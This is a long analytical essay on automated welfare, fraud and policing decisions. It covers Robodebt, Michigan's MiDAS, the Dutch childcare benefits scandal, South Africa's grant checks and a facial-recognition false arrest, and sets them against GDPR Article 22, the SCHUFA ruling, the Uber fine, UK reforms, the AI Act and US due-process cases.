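Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as a reversal of the onus of proof, and notes that the department could itself have demanded the payslips and bank statements. The earlier manual letters were formal legal notices, and ignoring one had legal consequences, but the officer would generally still ask the employer if the recipient didn't answer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had no legal duty to answer, yet if she didn't, the department raised the debt without asking the employer.

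The department also needed evidence that she had failed to report a change in her income before it could add the 10% penalty, because a person can be overpaid without being at fault. Internal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that an averaged debt was enough to show this, so the department used an unsupported figure as proof first of an overpayment and then of misconduct.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

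Many people were in a position to object to the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned publicly about averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

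The Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and criticised the scheme's transparency, usability and fairness, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available". This was the best defence of the scheme, because officials often have to decide on incomplete information, recipients had a duty to report their income, and the department could correct a debt if better evidence arrived later. But Meers and colleagues acknowledge that the system would calculate an accurate debt only if the recipient was able and willing to enter the right figures. When a recipient entered nothing, the department's arithmetic was correct but relied on an assumption it had no evidence for.

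By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, though an appeal would have produced a ruling with wider effect. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out about them.

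When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department again used other evidence to recalculate the debt to nil, which was likely to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But its lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. That September, he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid.

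The 2021 judgment applied the same reasoning to the whole class. A debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have had a steady income. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each, and had recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The department later used payslips and bank statements to establish that some of the 433,000 did owe money.

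In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement over Robodebt and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that body's report, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled other officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four.

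The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, but followed Australian cases that call for more care when an allegation is more serious. It examined thousands of documents and questioned more than 40 witnesses, including the six. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. The recipients whom Robodebt penalised for failing to report income had far less protection.

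A second settlement followed in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including compensation for some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. Justice Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

Staff review alone might not have prevented the errors. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online version calculated debts and notified people of them. But staff had handled the 2015 pilot and a manual programme that year, and they too relied on the tax data when people did not respond. After the online version failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries,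 and averaging continued. An officer who checked the division in the example above would have confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. To find the error, the officer needed to ask the employer when the woman had worked, as officers had done before 2015.

### Michigan: fraud by questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Robodebt mostly accused people of owing money, but MiDAS also decided that claimants had lied to get it. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and in some cases spread an employer's quarterly wage total evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly totals.

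When the records conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information, with a list of explanations such as "I needed the money". She had ten days to answer, but the agency often posted the questions to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she didn't reply, or chose certain answers, the system issued a fraud determination. She then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a dispute over $1,000 could become a demand for $5,000. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

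Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot show. An employer may have entered the wrong week, or the claimant may have misunderstood a question about when she was paid. MiDAS inferred intent from the mismatch and a missed deadline or ticked box. It was then up to the claimant to appeal, usually within 30 days of a notice she might not have seen.

The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud determinations that MiDAS had made without staff between October 2013 and August 2015, and found that about 85% were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 of them found that 93% were wrong. The agency also reviewed about 22,600 determinations in which staff had some part, and about 44% of those, or nearly 10,000, were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't attribute the whole difference in error rates to their involvement.

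In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a claim that the system had violated due process. Three years later, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under its constitution. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that switched MiDAS on with the nine years and $20 million settlement it took to undo the harm. He compares MiDAS with predictive models used elsewhere, including one that Los Angeles County uses to offer help to people at risk of homelessness. The comparison helps show who bears the consequences of an error, but the false accusations in Michigan came mainly from fixed rules about mismatches and missing answers.

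### The Netherlands: a risk model and an all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a statistical model and a harsh rule. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to be able to show afterwards what they had spent. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why it had flagged a family.

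An official who asked such a family for documents might find a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Suppose childcare cost €11,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents had proof of paying only €900 of the remaining €1,000. Until 2019, the authority would generally demand the entire €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law in many cases until it abandoned it in October 2019.

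The burden here differed from that in Robodebt, because it is reasonable to ask parents who claim a childcare benefit to show that they paid for childcare. The harm came from what the authority concluded when parents couldn't prove they had paid the full amount. It treated parents with a gap of €100 as entitled to nothing, and often recorded that they had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Many parents sent in documents repeatedly without learning which one was missing.

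Nor did every case begin with the model. The authority also investigated whole childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud. In one operation in 2014, it stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used the same agency, before establishing what any of them had done. This was a group inference made by people. (SyRI, a Dutch risk-profiling system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020, was a separate programme.)

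Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

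Staff were involved in almost every stage of this process, and judges heard many of the appeals. But a careful official who followed the all-or-nothing rule would still have demanded the full amount. Her review could at most have protected families from being selected for examination by the model, and she couldn't see why it had selected them.

### South Africa: every deposit as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the system in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and, in many cases, made the result of an automated check final. The checks searched government databases and looked for deposits in the applicant's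 bank account.

The system could correctly detect a R500 deposit in an account, but it then treated the deposit as income. The money could have been a short-term loan or a payment the applicant was collecting for a neighbour. Counting a deposit as income until the applicant showed otherwise reversed the burden of proof. The initial demand for information did not, because a grant applicant ordinarily has to show that she qualifies. Applicants could appeal only online, which is a serious obstacle for people too poor to buy data.

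About 16 million people received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did by 2022. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people fell within the target group. The gap suggests that a very large number of them were excluded, but it doesn't show how many people the checks wrongly refused, because the 2022 regulations also changed other parts of the process and some people may have stopped applying.

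The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Gaffley thinks authorities that rely on automated decisions have to monitor whether the results meet constitutional requirements, but he does not take the ruling to mean that such decisions are unlawful in themselves.

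The government appealed the ruling, and when Gaffley wrote on 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case the next day. An appeal in South Africa normally suspends the order under challenge, so the High Court's decision did not by itself end the checks.

By design, there was almost no human review here. Checking the same data again would not have been enough, because an official who saw only "deposit: R500" could not have known whether it was a loan or a wage. Someone would have had to ask the applicant and be willing to accept her answer.

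### Angela Lipps: a match that officers acted on

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent five months in jail because facial recognition software linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren, and she was released on 24 December 2025. Her case is one of two in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, a Route Fifty commentary by the researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson. They argue that people treat the probabilities AI systems produce as certainties.

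Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. To find a suspect, it compares a camera image with a large collection of photographs and returns the closest ones. As with the database search that led police to Martell Chubbs, a large enough collection can contain innocent people who match by coincidence, whether or not it contains the offender. The risk is greater with facial recognition because a blurred picture distinguishes people far less well than a good DNA profile.

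A detective in Fargo checked the match by comparing the bank's surveillance images with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, and concluded that she resembled the suspect in her face, build and hair. But the software had selected her because she looked like the suspect, so he could be expected to find a resemblance even if she was innocent. His comparison therefore added much less evidence than it seemed to. He may also have deferred to the software, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have studied in many experiments.

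Evidence of another kind would have helped more. Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the crimes. The prosecution formally had the burden of proof, and no court convicted her. But police can arrest someone on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires, so in practice she stayed in jail until her lawyer obtained the records and the case collapsed.

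The commentary's other case shows a different failure, in which police did not act on a correct human review. In October 2025, an AI camera system at a Baltimore school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. School security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but police still came and handcuffed the student, 17-year-old Taki Allen, at gunpoint.

### Where the errors came from

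Predictions from correlations are to blame for only some of these cases. The objection that a group frequency cannot prove what one person did applies well to the Dutch risk scores, but less directly to the face match, which compared an image from the crime with Lipps's own photograph, as a DNA test compares two profiles. The match's value as evidence against her depended on how many other people would also have matched.

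The objection mostly doesn't apply to Robodebt. The tax office's total was evidence about the recipient herself, and in the worked example it was correct, but it wasn't evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. The software applied a fixed formula, so training data would not have improved it. MiDAS and the South African checks also relied mainly on written rules, and the records they used were sometimes wrong and often contained too little information to support the conclusion.

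A more accurate model could have reduced the number of families the Dutch authority examined without cause, but it would not have changed the rule that made a family repay €10,000 over a gap of €100. That required someone with the power to change the rule. In Australia, the tribunal members who saw the problem most clearly could correct only the case in front of them.

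## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

Robodebt's online system raised debts without anyone examining the case, whereas Dutch officials handled the files of the parents they pursued over childcare benefit. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. It largely leaves decisions that a person makes with a computer's help to other laws, so a claimant's rights can depend on what an official did with her file.

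### From a French ban to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, which contained an early form of the rule on automated decisions. It banned courts from basing a decision about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

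The EU adopted the weaker version for all its members in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission had argued in 1992 that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This is an odd reason for the rule, because it concerns people who defer to a machine, while the rule applies only when no person really decides.

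The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, kept the right as Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the new version explicitly mentions profiling. On the usual reading, it also covers automated processing without profiling, so a formula that divides a year's wages by 26 can fall under Article 22 just as a machine-learning model can.

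### Conditions and exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on her or affects her "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

A flag that only places a claim in a queue for review probably doesn't meet the last condition, because the claimant keeps her money and her rights. If the same flag immediately stops her payments, it very probably does. Calling the suspension provisional doesn't change this, because she still has to pay her rent while the payments are stopped.

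The article makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Even under these exceptions, an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

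The text describes a "right", but the EU's data protection regulators read it as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice of the EU agreed in 2023. A prohibition applies even if nobody has objected, so it also protects people who don't know that a computer decided their case and so wouldn't know to exercise a right.

### Decisions under statute

Public authorities usually have to rely on the second exception. They rarely have a contract with the people they make decisions about, and the GDPR's preamble advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power. For example, a claimant who needs a benefit to buy food can't freely refuse the conditions attached to it.

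Article 22 itself grants the right to human intervention under the other two exceptions. Under the statutory exception, it instead requires the law authorising the decision to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice held that these measures must include at least the same three rights (to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision), as well as appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The phrase alone could be read less strictly, as leaving the choice of measures to each parliament.

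Suspecting fraud does not give an authority a general exemption. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as something that a law may expressly authorise. Without such a law, an EU benefit authority that automatically stops payments to flagged claimants will struggle to find another exception.

Germany has used this exception cautiously. Its general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. A separate rule for social benefits allows automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. A rule like this could have helped the South African applicant whose R500 deposit was really a loan, if someone had read her explanation.

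A separate EU directive from 2016 applies to police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. Article 22 of the GDPR covers legal effects of any kind, while the directive covers only adverse ones, so the directive restricts an automated decision that clears a suspect less than one that harms her.

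### How much a person has to do

The hardest word to interpret in Article 22 is "solely". If any human action were enough to escape the prohibition, an authority could have an employee approve every automated decision without considering it. The regulators' guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, require human involvement to be meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators follow them and courts often take them into account.

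The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers both to have the power to overrule the system and to use that power when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

If an official approves all 200 refusals that a system recommends in a month without opening the files, the refusals are still solely automated. They probably are not if she reads every file and agrees each time, although the log of her decisions would look the same.

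The log is still useful evidence if we know something about the system's accuracy. Suppose a careful reader would reject 1% of its recommendations. The chance that a batch of 200 contains none the official should reject is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so a perfect record of approvals wouldn't be very suspicious. If a careful reader would reject 5%, the chance falls to about one in 28,500. An official who approved all 200 would then almost certainly be missing errors, perhaps because she isn't reading the files. An authority that wants to rely on her involvement should therefore record what she opened and why she agreed, as well as how often she agreed.

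An official who may override the system but never does is harder to classify. She formally has the authority that the guidelines call for. But she may need a manager's permission to override the system and not to follow it, or have a daily target that leaves two minutes for each file. She may also see only the score and a short summary, in which case she isn't considering all the relevant data. Under the Dutch draft, an official who never overrules a system that is often wrong would fail the test, whatever her formal powers. If the system is nearly always right, the lack of overrides shows very little about the quality of her review.

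The organisation may have to prove that its reviewers had a real part in the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whose accounts the ride company Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had been involved in the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's part was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

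Some officials examine a case carefully but can't change the outcome, like the Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule to childcare benefit. It would be strange to call their demands for repayment automated, because a person could have reached the same result without a computer. Article 22 was therefore no remedy for that rule.

### Relying on another body's score

The body that calculates a score often doesn't make the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. After a negative report from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to someone known in court as OQ. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

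German courts had accepted that argument before. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that a score was not an automated decision if it was only the basis for a decision that a person still had to make. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

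The court's main reason was that Article 22 might otherwise apply to neither company. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as preparation. SCHUFA could then say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that a person had made its decision. The bank also couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

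The court did not fix a percentage for "strongly", but it relied on the referring court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The refusal rate among applicants with low scores is a better test than how often the bank and the score agree overall. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 have low scores. It refuses 98 of those 100, and also refuses 200 of the other 900 for its own reasons. The score has practically decided the matter for applicants with low scores, because only 2% of them get a loan, even though the bank departs from the score in about 20% of all cases.

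Whether the ruling covers public authorities is open to some argument, because its wording concerns contracts and a claimant has no contract with a benefit office. But its reasoning fits a council that buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payments whenever a score is high. Even if the statute says that a council officer decides, the contractor's score determines the outcome in most cases.

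Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a score used inside one authority. The public employment service had built a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups that affected the support they could get. The service stressed that its advisers made the final decision. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if the advisers' choice of group depended heavily on it, and sent the case back to examine how they would use it.

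If courts follow this approach, an authority can't just point to an official's formal power to decide when she nearly always follows the score. But courts could take the approach too far, because officials should rely heavily on some outputs, such as a correct calculation of a claimant's age. The case for treating reliance as automation is much stronger when the output is an uncertain prediction and the official could have looked at better evidence.

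The law firm Michalsons explains that the Court of Justice returned the SCHUFA case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law allowed the scoring under the statutory exception. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, national lawmakers may not settle the balance between a company's interests and a person's in advance for every case.

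### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition. The case is about a company, but it is closer than SCHUFA to a government suspending benefits on suspicion of fraud.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and helped with the investigation. *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL's statement on the resulting fine, attributes it to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The deactivations affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber.

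The Dutch authority treated the temporary block on a driver as a decision, before anyone had finally concluded that the driver had committed fraud. A benefit authority that automatically suspends payments until it has checked a claim would face much the same objection, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises the suspension. A claimant could be evicted before the state pays any arrears, so the benefit authority couldn't fully answer the objection by arguing that claimants eventually get their money, whereas a blocked driver may never recover the lost fares.

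EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board that brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adds that Uber told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, notes that Uber disagrees with the decision and says it has human reviews. The findings concern 2018 to 2022, so any reviews Uber carries out today would not refute them.

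The authority found that nobody had reviewed the deactivations, so it didn't have to decide how careful a review must be. The Amsterdam appeal court's 2023 judgment is more useful on that question.

Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. Public bodies face less risk from fines, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its regulator can impose them on public bodies. The Netherlands allows this, but the €2.75 million fine over the tax authority's use of nationality data was about one three-hundredth of Uber's.

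### Britain's permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Significant decisions may now, in most cases, be solely automated if the organisation provides safeguards.

Under Article 22A, the law itself defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. An official who merely confirms a fraud score would struggle to pass the test, although British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment.

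Article 22B still bars organisations from using sensitive data in a significant, solely automated decision unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Benefit claims based on illness or disability necessarily contain health data, so a department could automate a decision about undeclared wages much more easily than one about whether a claimant is well enough to work.

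Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike the list in the text of the EU article, these safeguards also cover decisions made under statute. A claimant in Britain may therefore have clearer rights after an automated decision, but weaker protection against having one made.

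Suppose a system wrongly stops the payments of 1,000 people. An official who had to examine each case first could prevent some of the errors before anyone lost money. If an official reviews a case only when someone asks, all 1,000 lose money at first, and those who don't ask may never get it back. Many won't know to ask. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

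Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to prevent sham reviews, for instance by excluding reviews in which the reviewer sees only a score. They could also use it to approve a fairly light check, which is a concern because the government runs such systems itself.

DWP has promised that staff will make every decision after its new model selects a Universal Credit claim. Data protection law doesn't strictly require this, and since 1998 social security law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. Articles 22B and 22C don't apply as long as staff meaningfully make those decisions. If their reviews became a formality, the safeguards would apply, whatever DWP called the reviews.

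### The EU's unfinished amendment

The EU may also change its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases where such decisions are allowed. The three exceptions and the safeguards would stay.

The new structure matters mainly in unclear cases. Read literally, "you may do this only in cases A, B and C" permits exactly the same things as "you may not do this except in cases A, B and C". But courts normally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they are more likely to read a list of permissions generously.

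The more practical change concerns contracts. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would answer the argument that a bank's automated loan decision isn't "necessary" because an employee could have made it. PPC Land suggests that Uber's case would have looked different under this rule. It might have, but Uber would still have had to show that deactivating drivers automatically was necessary for its contracts with them, and to let them obtain human intervention.

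In February 2026 the board of national regulators and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to both changes. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) recommends wording under which a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies. The two bodies also ask lawmakers to confirm that people could still invoke Article 22 as a right. They accept that the possibility of a human decision shouldn't by itself rule out an automated one, but they want the law to say so only in its preamble. In their view, automation is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method is available, whether automated or not.

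The dispute about contracts hardly matters for a public authority acting under statute, and the dispute about structure matters only a little, because the authority would still need a law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. The change could matter more in borderline cases, for example if an authority argued that a vaguely worded statute was enough.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to reject the restructuring early on. The first draft of its position dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Early coverage concentrated on cookies and AI training, and it is less clear whether the final 179-page text changes Article 22.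 If it also leaves the article unchanged, the Commission's version will need strong support in the European Parliament to be adopted.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The institutions can't start talks on a final text until Parliament has a position. EU leaders asked in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, and this one will evidently miss that date. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

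### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem by regulating how systems are designed. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Some systems used in policing, asylum and the courts are also high-risk. It may be debatable whether a model that only selects benefit claims for review falls into this category, but a system that profiles people for one of the listed uses is high-risk even if it only does preparatory work.

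Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
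- stop the system safely.

The authority that uses the system has to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this gives a claimant the right to have a person decide her case. If one team monitored a system that handles thousands of claims and stepped in only when something looked wrong, that might satisfy Article 14. But the individual decisions would still be solely automated, so the authority would need an exception under Article 22. If an official instead made every decision herself, using a system whose output nobody could interpret properly, Article 22 would probably not apply, but the system could breach Article 14.

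The two laws also cover different technology. The AI Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula or most of MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, whether by a model or a spreadsheet.

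Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An authority may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Even if the rule had applied to Angela Lipps's case, it might not have kept her out of jail, because a second officer comparing the same photographs could have seen the same resemblance.

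These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines.

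A benefit authority that introduces a high-risk system this winter will therefore have about a year before Article 14 applies. Systems already in use may have longer. The 2024 Act generally exempted them unless their design changed significantly, but required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

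## Notice, reasons, appeal and outright bans

Legislatures and courts also rely on safeguards other than human involvement. They can require an authority to warn people before it acts, explain its decisions, offer an appeal or assess a system before using it, and they can ban some uses outright. Which problems a safeguard can catch depends largely on who has to act. A notice doesn't help a claimant who never reads it, while a ban requires no action from her but works only if a regulator enforces it.

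### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York could stop a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this violated due process. Before stopping payments, the state had to give the recipient timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to present evidence orally and confront opposing witnesses. The hearing didn't have to resemble a trial, and the state didn't have to provide a lawyer. But the official who decided had to be impartial and state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

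According to ESCR-Net's *Goldberg v. Kelly et al., 397 U.S. 254 (1970)*, the court found that an eligible welfare recipient's interest in uninterrupted food, clothing, housing and medical care clearly outweighed the state's interest in keeping its costs down.

A hearing like this works well for catching factual mistakes about one person. A claimant whose caseworker believes that her former partner still lives with her can bring his new tenancy agreement. The hearing works less well when the accusation comes from a comparison of two databases, because the only witness to confront is an official who may know nothing more than that the computer found a mismatch. The claimant needs the two records and an explanation of how the software compared them, which a notice designed for caseworkers' decisions may not include.

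A welfare recipient who appeals also has to attend the hearing, and if she has a job, she may have to give up a day's pay to do so. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that many safeguards are virtually identical to those that agencies introduced after the court's rulings of the 1970s, although welfare has changed a great deal. The 1996 welfare law gave agencies strong incentives to cut the number of recipients, and its work requirements mean that more recipients have jobs.

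### Weighing a hearing against its cost

The court took a more cautious view of hearings six years later. George Eldridge received disability benefits, and in 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and an independent consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disputed one point in writing. The agency stopped his benefits anyway, and he sued for a hearing before the cut. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) rejected his claim and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

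- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work that those safeguards would involve.

All three counted against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the court assumed that losing them would usually cause less hardship than losing welfare. Eligibility decisions relied mainly on medical reports, which a person can answer in writing. Hearings for everyone would have been expensive. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped, and that the parents and children slept in one bed.

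Suppose software selects 1,000 people for a benefit cut of $300 a month, and 150 of the cuts are wrong. Without a prior hearing, the people wrongly cut get their money back after six months. A short hearing before the cut would cost $150 per person, delay every cut by a month and catch 100 of the mistakes. It would spare those 100 people a temporary loss of $1,800 each, or $180,000 in total. The agency would spend $150,000 on the hearings and another $255,000 on a month's benefits for the 850 people whose cuts were correct. On these figures, the hearings are worthwhile only if a dollar wrongly withheld from a claimant matters at least 2.25 times as much as a dollar of public money. That is easy to believe when the claimant is about to miss her rent. Courts have to make the same comparison, though they don't calculate it this way.

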